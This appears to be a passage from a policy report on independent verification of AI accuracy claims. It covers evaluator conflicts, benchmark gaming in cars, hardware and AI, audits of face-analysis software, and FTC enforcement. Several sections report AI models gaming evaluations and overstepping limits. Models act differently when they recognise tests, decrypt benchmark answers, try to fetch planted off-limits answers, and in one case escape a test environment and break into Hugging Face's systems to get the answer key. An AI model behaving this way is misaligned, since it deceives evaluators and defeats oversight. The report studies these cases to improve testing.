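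One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

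METR's point about timing is a good answer for that investigation, but it doesn't settle who should work on the next one. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. If someone has a close family tie to a board member, keeping them off the assessment would be safer than disclosing the tie, even if METR has few people with the same skills.

The two criticisms also suggest opposite biases. Friends at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while a movement that worries about AI might make the evaluator, or its donors, too ready to find danger. Both biases could be present, and we can't assume they cancel out. Concern about AI catastrophe has little bearing on whether a detector mislabels blog posts, so for most accuracy tests the company ties matter more. But an accuracy tester's donors could have other interests, such as a teachers'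 union that funds a test of automated grading and may hope for a low score.

### FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows what happens when a developer pays for a test and the public finds out late. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25 percent. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

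In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the agreement with OpenAI had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder to tell contributors earlier. He also said OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 so it could check scores independently.

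When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, and the model scored about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's score came from an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch's from a later set of 290. The different problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, o3 would have scored only 16 percent on that set. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power.

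Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the company's score. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might have been much smaller. But outsiders have to trust a company a great deal when it pays for a test, owns the questions, sees most of the answers and can keep its role secret. Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by naming the funder from the start and finishing the sealed set before OpenAI announced a score.

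The scores are now only of historical interest. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section, and Epoch declared that tier saturated.

### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an arrangement much like Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors of AI systems, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms. The proposal is about safety testing, but the same arrangement could work for accuracy claims.

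Neutral assignment and pooled fees would deal with two of Gujarat's main problems, since a developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor or hold back the auditor's fee. Accreditation is less reassuring, because Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates, renewed every two years, and 29 percent of their readings still falsely showed compliance.

The four main recommendations don't include back-checks or paying testers for accuracy, although the government's oversight of auditors could include both. Back-checks of accuracy tests would be cheap. Suppose a tester, to please a detector's maker, reports that the detector got 392 of 400 texts right when it got 372. If a second tester rechecks a random 80 of the 400, the chance of missing all 20 false passes is only about 1 percent. Any bonus should depend on how well the two testers agree, because a bonus tied to the detector's score would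 bias the tester, toward the developer if it rewarded high scores and against the developer if it rewarded finding failures.

The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. The law required Gujarat's factories to submit an audit (about 30 percent failed to in a given year), but a company that expects a poor score could stay out of the clearinghouse. One that had joined could leave after a bad result, unless the rules committed it for several years. Companies would have more reason to join if hospitals and other large customers refused to buy from those that hadn't.

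The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. That is a reason to let private auditors do the testing, but politics could also influence a federal clearinghouse that decides who qualifies as an auditor. A public random draw from all accredited auditors with the right skills would leave less room for favoritism than assignment by officials.

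Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with rules on who counts as an independent assessor. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute originally ran, as a precedent for keeping the fund's management separate from the companies. A private fund could start sooner than a federal body, but it would still need a rule that stops developers from choosing their own assessor, because pooling the money does little good if they can pick a lenient one.

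Financial regulation shows how hard such a rule is to pass. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

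### Testers who take no money but need access

A tester that accepts no fees, shares or free credits may still need a company's permission to do the work. Losing access to a developer's internal records could end the tester's main project and leave its staff with less to publish. In the formula from Gujarat, continued access replaces future business, and a reputation for being easy to work with makes that access more likely.

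Stock analysts have faced this problem. Chen and Matsumoto (2006) compared analysts who issued favorable and unfavorable recommendations on a company. Before a US rule of 2000 stopped companies from sharing important information selectively, analysts who issued favorable recommendations went on to make relatively better forecasts, which suggests that managers were telling them more. The study measured access only indirectly, but an evaluator who sees critics get less information has an obvious reason to avoid criticizing the company.

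A commenter on a LessWrong post compared AI assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The comparison isn't exact, because Enron paid Andersen tens of millions of dollars a year. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and wrote the post, agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning." He said Redwood was mostly not in that position, because losing its official relationships with AI developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its survival.

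Shlegeris's post also describes a dilemma in assessing companies that refuse access. If assessors fill the gaps with their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by hiding it. If they assume the worst, the company can tell its staff and customers that the assessors don't know what they are talking about. Some people at Google DeepMind reacted roughly this way when AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, gave Google a low mark for security because the company had disclosed little. For an accuracy claim, the tester can avoid guessing by reporting "not verified" and naming the records the company withheld.

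An evaluator that works with several companies, and can do useful research without any of them, has less to lose from a critical report. A contract can also help by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds. The company could then end access early only for a specific breach, such as leaking trade secrets. A tester with an ordinary paid account doesn't need these protections unless the company bans the account.

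## Keeping the test from being gamed

An honest, well-paid tester can still get a misleading score. The product may behave differently during a test, its maker may have designed it around that test, or the maker may have tried many versions and submitted the one that did best. Car and computer makers have done all of these things, as have AI developers and their models. With AI, some of this can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

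### Recognizing the test

US regulators used to approve diesel cars by running them on laboratory rollers on a published schedule of speeds. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesels with software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength when the pattern matched the laboratory schedule and turned them down on the road.

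Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a California laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels.

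Buying the cars anonymously wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because Volkswagen put the software in every diesel of that type it sold. The laboratory's instruments worked properly, but the low emissions they measured occurred only in laboratories.

The AI counterpart to Volkswagen's test-detecting software is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike that software, evaluation awareness doesn't have to be programmed deliberately. It seems to come with a general ability to work out what situation a text describes.

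Recent models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1 percent of its test samples for that model, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. The rate also depends on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks from its own staff, only 9.6 percent of the transcripts showed awareness.

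A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognized it. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor had identified fewer tests (72 percent) and disclosed it more often (11 percent). So a falling rate of remarks can go with rising awareness. (The 80 percent needs a companion figure for how often the model took real use for a test, since a model that called everything a test would score 100.)

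Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for unstated awareness that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in 6.5 percent of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, while the model's written reasoning showed awareness in only 0.8 percent. These methods are new and could miss cases or raise false alarms.

### What awareness does to a score

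The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, as the Volkswagens did. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model that Apollo Research describes, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, which fits the Volkswagen pattern.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false one made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

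A small experiment from the same month suggests the opposite for one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what the test is for.

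Anthropic said that evaluation awareness had so far only modestly affected the behavior of Claude Sonnet 5. For the newer Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internals linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company didn't report how those choices changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't correct the score for it.

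None of these experiments measured plain accuracy. A model has less obvious reason to answer a chemistry question differently in a test, and a simple text detector cannot recognize that it is being tested. Agents are a greater concern, because if an agent takes fewer shortcuts when a task looks like a benchmark, its advertised success rate will be higher than the rate customers get.

A tester can estimate this effect by writing tasks in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like a customer's request, with the usual untidy files and vague wording. If the agent succeeds on 93 percent of the exam-like tasks and 90 percent of the others, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The tester needs about 1,350 tasks in each form to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small. With 400 in each form, the tester can reliably detect only larger gaps.

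### Tuning to the test

In 2012 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many cars did badly at first. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned the top rating of "good."

The institute then crashed seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side, into a barrier on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor, because the passenger's side caved in up to 13 inches further than the driver's side had in its test, and the door opened. Two of the SUVs that looked the same on both sides under the bumper covers still protected the passenger noticeably less than the driver, so inspecting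 the cars wouldn't have been enough to find the difference.

In an older crash test involving more of the car's front, the RAV4 protected both sides about equally. The institute explains that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a maker selling worldwide has to strengthen both. No other organization ran the newer test.

The institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, and the work probably saved lives, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. IIHS reports that drivers of cars rated good in this test are 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The score was accurate for the driver, and buyers were wrong only if they assumed it also covered the passenger.

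The institute fixed this by testing the passenger's side too. Consumer Reports says the institute made passenger protection a condition of its top award for 2018, and just 15 vehicles met that year's stricter requirements. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs rated good on the passenger's side, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

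AI developers can raise a model's test score by training it on material that resembles the test. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site. Increasing that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but barely improved its results on other tasks. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain in Arena's own rankings. That's correct, but the experiment still shows that training on test-like material can raise a benchmark score much more than it improves a model's other abilities.

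Contamination is the extreme case, in which the training data contain the test questions. It can happen by accident, since benchmarks circulate on the web and developers train on much of it. Testers can measure it by writing new questions that match the old ones in topic, format and difficulty, then comparing scores on the two sets. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

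Suppose a model gets 95 percent of 400 old questions right and 88 percent of 400 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a 7-point gap, since its standard error is about 2 points, but the new questions might be harder. The tester can check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither, or to a model whose training ended before the old questions appeared. If this comparison group scores 3 points lower on the new set, contamination explains about 4 points at most, and uncertainty in the group's own scores makes that estimate even less precise.

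### Models that look up the answers

A model with web access can find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on a benchmark that tests for facts that are hard to find online. Some of the answers appeared in academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where the model could come across them while searching. In some cases, the model also recognized which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the official answers.

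In a much more serious case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a combination of its models, one already public and one still in testing, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test they were taking. Both companies noticed suspicious activity. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), an opinion piece in favor of independent verification, argues that the public knows about the incident only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

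Most discussion of the incident has been about security, but it also matters for measuring accuracy. A score is meaningless if the system obtained the answer key, and an automatic grader that checks only final answers can't detect this. Testers of agents therefore have to keep the answers on machines the agent can't reach, and read a sample of the transcripts, including some from successful runs.

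OpenAI later tested whether models would take the same kind of shortcut. It took some of the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark and planted a copy of the answer somewhere off limits. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to get the planted copy in 55.4 percent of cases at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't prove the model would respect every such limit. It also found that Astra's reasoning often included discussion of whether the task was deliberately impossible, and says that evaluations where a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like contaminated ones.

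### Choosing what to submit

Computer makers test their own machines on a suite of programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium. They choose the settings, including the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip. In February 2024 SPEC ruled against an Intel compiler that many of them had chosen. It added a note to more than 2,600 published results, mostly for one generation of server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

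According to the note reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program in a way that would help few others. Intel had tuned the compiler, and the computer makers submitted results that benefited from it. A customer could have reproduced the score with the same compiler, but wouldn't have seen the same gain on ordinary software.

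Only one of the ten programs in the suite was affected. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so even doubling that program's speed would raise the score by only about 7 percent (2 to the power of 1/10 is about 1.07). That could still decide a close comparison between two servers.

AI developers can choose among versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on the site's ranking for image tasks. Google had 10, and The Decoder gives Amazon's total as 7. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.)

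Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten variants, each with a true score of 80 and a standard error of 1 point. Each variant has about a 93.3 percent chance of scoring below 81.5, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The best score therefore exceeds 81.5 about half the time, and on average it is 1.54 points too high. The table shows this effect for detectors with a true accuracy of 93 percent, each tested on its own 400 texts, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points.

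| Equally good versions tried | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess for the detector, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.9 |

How much Meta or anyone else gained on Chatbot Arena by testing multiple variants is in dispute. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64 percent of votes against its opponent, compared with 50 percent if the two were equal. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which corresponds to a win rate of just under 52 percent.

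The difference comes from the assumed spread in the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a spread of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose their spread arbitrarily and that it mixes luck with real differences in quality. It also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

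In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena pointed out that this 17-point difference is unremarkable, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points. But a developer can benefit from such chance differences by publishing only its best score. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. This seems a more reasonable estimate of the effect of luck alone than 100 points, and the effect would shrink as more votes came in.

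Arena's defense holds only if the winning variant is the one people can use. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimized for the benchmark, and the version without that optimization did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. No statistical correction can fix this problem, because the score was for a different version from the one people could use.

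### Countermeasures and their limits

Secret questions, replaced regularly, are the main protection against contamination. However, someone has to keep writing new ones, and scores from different rounds become harder to compare because one batch may be easier than the last. Repeating some questions in consecutive rounds makes comparison possible but gives those questions more chances to leak. Secrecy also does little to prevent broader tuning, because a developer who knows that a test consists of short multiple-choice questions can train for that format without seeing any of them.

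Tests drawn from real use are harder for a model to recognize and harder for a developer to tune for, since doing well on them is close to doing well for customers. OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra write that turn while another model simulated the tools. A third model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

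Few outside testers have real users' conversations to test with. These conversations are private, the developer may already have trained on them, and they rarely come with a correct answer. A tester could ask customers to donate past work for experts to label, though volunteers may not be typical users.

Comparing test results with results in the field exposed Volkswagen's cheating. This comparison can reveal a problem even if the tester doesn't know the cause. But a gap doesn't prove gaming, because roads have hills and cold mornings, and customers may give an AI product harder tasks than the test did. The West Virginia team's BMW helped distinguish cheating from harder conditions, because it drove in similar conditions without the huge excess emissions. An AI tester can make the same kind of check by comparing several products on the same field data. If all of them do 5 points worse than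 in the test, the test was probably too easy. If only one does, its developer should explain the gap.

Buying the product anonymously is a good answer to the Llama 4 problem, but it doesn't help if the ordinary product detects the test or is tuned to it. For example, the cars the IIHS bought from dealers were still stronger on one side.

To limit selection, Singh and colleagues propose allowing each developer perhaps three private variants at a time and publishing every score, with no withdrawals. Choosing the best of even three would add 0.85 standard errors to the score, so publishing all the scores matters more than the exact limit. For developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena instead planned to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh data corrects for luck because the winner's second score falls back, on average, to its true level. Neither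 rule can stop a developer from building a private imitation of the test and running it a thousand times. That would still be tuning, but the final score would come from questions that played no part in choosing the variant.

Penalties deter only deliberate gaming that somebody is likely to discover. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back cars. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the Intel optimization, but buyers had probably been relying on some of the old results for a year by then, and SPEC left those online with the note. Penalties involving evaluation awareness need more care, because a developer that had to pay whenever it reported awareness would have a good reason to stop looking for it. Any penalty should therefore depend on whether the advertised figure was misleading.

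### Secret tests and public trust

Secrecy protects a test but makes it harder for anyone else to check. If 20 of the 400 labels are wrong, a developer who can't see the labels can't point out the errors, and customers have to take the tester's word. Openness helped in both hardware cases. The West Virginia researchers could compare their readings with a published limit, and SPEC's records list the compiler used for each result, so ServeTheHome could check around 100 results itself.

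Openness also made the gaming possible. Volkswagen's engineers knew the driving schedule used in the laboratory test, and Intel's engineers had SPEC's benchmark programs. A sensible tester would publish the method from the start (how it found the test items, who labeled them, and how the scoring works) and keep only the items secret.

For a single test of an accuracy claim, the texts need to stay secret only until the last run. The tester can then release all 400 with their labels and verdicts, as a registered plan may already require, so that anyone can look for mistakes. Once released, the texts are useless for testing later versions, because those versions may have trained on them.

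Testers who run a test every few months can publish each batch of questions when they retire it, and let an independent reviewer inspect the current batch under a confidentiality agreement. Readers can then check the retired questions themselves and rely on the reviewer for the current ones. Medical records may never be publishable, so a second laboratory with its own patients is a better check there than a promise that the first laboratory did its work properly.

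Publishing a test would do less harm if developers left test material out of their training data. Some benchmark makers add a "canary string," a unique piece of text that makes copies easy to find and remove. It works only if people who copy the questions keep the string and developers filter for it. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests also filtering out information about specific tests and monitoring methods, but says the case for this still rests largely on intuition. Outsiders can rarely confirm what developers have filtered, so a tester who needs a trustworthy score next year should budget for new questions.

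## Publishing the result and getting the claim corrected

A published score of 93 percent doesn't help customers who see only the developer's advertised figure of 98 percent. The developer can respond by improving the product, lowering the claim or ignoring the result. The best-known evidence on how companies respond comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

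### Whether public audits change products

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

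| Company | Error, all faces: first audit | August 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women: first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the named companies had made before the audit. That is what we would expect if the publicity prompted the named companies' improvements.

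The comparison has an obvious gap, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and software companies release updates anyway. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its product to them. (Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its software, which is a good reason to record versions.)

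*Saving Face* (2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, used a new set of celebrity photographs. Companies audited earlier again had smaller gaps between groups, so the improvement wasn't limited to the original photographs. By then Amazon had also released an update after an audit named it. But for both Amazon and Microsoft, the gaps were smallest in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. The study suggests that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publish results on, much as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that the crash test hit.

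Companies sometimes withdraw a feature instead of correcting their claims about it. Twitter stopped using an algorithm that cropped most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that it favored white faces, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

So public testing probably changes some products, at least at large companies with reputations to protect and engineers who can fix the problem. There is much less reason to expect improvements from a small firm that sells a model someone else built. Such a firm may be unable to improve the product, but it can always correct its accuracy claim.

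### From the result to a correction

Suppose the tester has finished testing the hypothetical AI-text detector, which scored 372 out of 400. The remaining steps could go like this.

1. The tester sends the company the registered plan, the version and dates tested, the score, and the 28 texts that the detector seems to have got wrong.
2. The company has a fixed time to dispute the labels or show that the tester used the wrong version or settings. Two weeks is probably enough for 28 texts, though a hospital would need longer to check patient records.
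3. On a date set in advance, the tester publishes the method, the texts, the verdicts and the company's full reply, whether or not the detector passed.
4. The company corrects the claim and dates the correction.
5. The tester, or another one, repeats the test when the system changes.

The company's reply can change the score but shouldn't delay its publication. If the company shows that five of the 28 labels were wrong, and a check of the other texts finds no mistakes in its favor, the score rises to 377, still ten short of the pass mark.

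A useful correction might read: "Until March 2027 we advertised 98 percent accuracy. In an independent test that month, version 4 correctly labeled 93 percent of 400 blog posts and product descriptions." The correction belongs on every page that carried the old figure and in an email to customers and resellers. A company that quietly deletes the figure stops misleading new customers, but existing customers keep trusting the product as much as before.

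### Flaw reports and coordinated disclosure

A test result gives a rate, whereas a flaw report describes a particular failure that others can reproduce, such as a detector that flags almost every recipe as AI-written. A good report gives the product, version, date and settings, the exact inputs and outputs, and what the product should have done. It also includes estimates of how often the failure happens and whom it harms, and names any component that other products may share.

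In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately tells everyone who can fix it and agrees with them on a publication date. If the flaw affects many companies, a central coordinator can pass the report on. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 researchers, calls for such a system for general-purpose AI. Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has long campaigned for legal protection for researchers, says that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

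Workado's detector shows how the second problem could arise with an accuracy claim. Its model was free to download, so other companies could have been selling detectors built on it. Telling only Workado about the poor results on marketing copy would not have helped those companies' customers.

Coordination makes less sense for the accuracy score of a single product. Testers usually have nobody else to notify, and customers can protect themselves as soon as they know the figure, for example by no longer accusing writers over a single flag.

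### The evidence rule for advertising

If the company won't correct its claim, the tester can complain to the FTC. US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, a rule the agency set out in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider enough. If an advertisement says "tests prove" a claim, the advertiser must have tests that prove it.

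A company must have evidence for an accuracy claim before making it, so a company that guesses 98 percent breaks the rule even if a later test shows the guess was right. The FTC's charge against Workado relied partly on this rule.

The rule makes things easier for the tester, who can ask in a complaint what evidence the company had when it published the figure. But a private tester can't make the company answer, and only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. A competitor can sue over false advertising under a different federal law, though it generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just unsupported.

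### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's final order, issued on August 21, 2025, lasts 20 years and covers any product that Workado says can detect AI-made content. Workado may make a claim about how well such a product works only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. It must have that evidence whenever it makes or repeats the claim.

The record-keeping rules are the best part of the order. Workado must keep:

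- its test protocols and any changes to them, with the reasons for its choice of methods and metrics;
- the test data, where they came from, and the mix of human and AI-made items;
- its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses;
- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test;
- all statistical analyses, including preliminary ones.

For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on the claim. If it ran ten tests and advertised the best result, it would have to keep the other nine.

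Those files aren't public, however, and other testers have no right to see them. The FTC can require Workado to hand them over within ten days, and it can also interview willing staff and pose as a customer. The order lets Workado choose who runs the test, how many texts to use and which metric to report. It doesn't require refunds, although subscribers had paid $49 a month.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a further duty for Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions a provision with a matching title but doesn't contain it, and neither did the FTC's proposed order of April 2025. Perhaps the two sides dropped the provision in negotiation and forgot to remove the reference. Its absence is a loss because outsiders could have compared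 each new figure with the evidence behind it.

The email that Workado has to send its customers is weak too. It repeats the advertised 98 percent and says the FTC found no proof for it, but omits the two much lower figures in the complaint. It then says Workado hopes customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing." Only subscribers get the email, not people who used the free version, perhaps to check a student's essay.

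### The request for an independent test

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, supported the order but asked the FTC to also require independent testing of Workado's algorithms and bar the company from making any marketing claim that an independent party hadn't verified (EPIC, 2025). EPIC argued that ordinary customers can't test such claims and that the case showed companies can't be trusted to check their own products.

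The FTC declined in a letter of August 22, 2025, saying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint. In a second letter, it turned down the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had also asked for independent testing and for Workado to publish its detector's performance on its website. According to the FTC, the commissioners approved the order 3–0.

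The FTC's position is defensible, since Workado now faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it makes another unsupported claim. But Workado had advertised a figure without running any tests, and an independent test of a text detector is inexpensive. The FTC had also already required outside assessments in many privacy and data security settlements. If Workado chose and paid the tester, though, the test would have the same weakness as Gujarat's old pollution audits.

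Accuracy figures are easily misreported, even in EPIC's own letter. As another example of an inflated claim, the letter says Epic advertised its sepsis model as 76 to 83 percent accurate and that a study found 63 percent. Those numbers are areas under the curve, not accuracy, so a correction should name the metric as well as the number.

### Enforcement in 2026

"AI washing" is lawyers' term for false or exaggerated claims about AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted twelve FTC cases over such claims from the start of 2024 through August 2025, eight in 2024 and four in 2025. The next came nine months later, in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

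Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, disagrees that enforcement has softened and says the FTC started more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. The two counts may use different definitions. DLA Piper's count seems more reliable because the firm numbers each case as it comes.

In the May case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold businesses an AI service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC's complaints, the service didn't exist, and the firms were reselling email lists. They agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August. The FTC also charged the smaller firms with supplying the misleading sales material that Cox used. Although the case had little to do with measured accuracy, it suggests that a developer that gives its resellers a false accuracy figure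 could also be liable for their advertisements.

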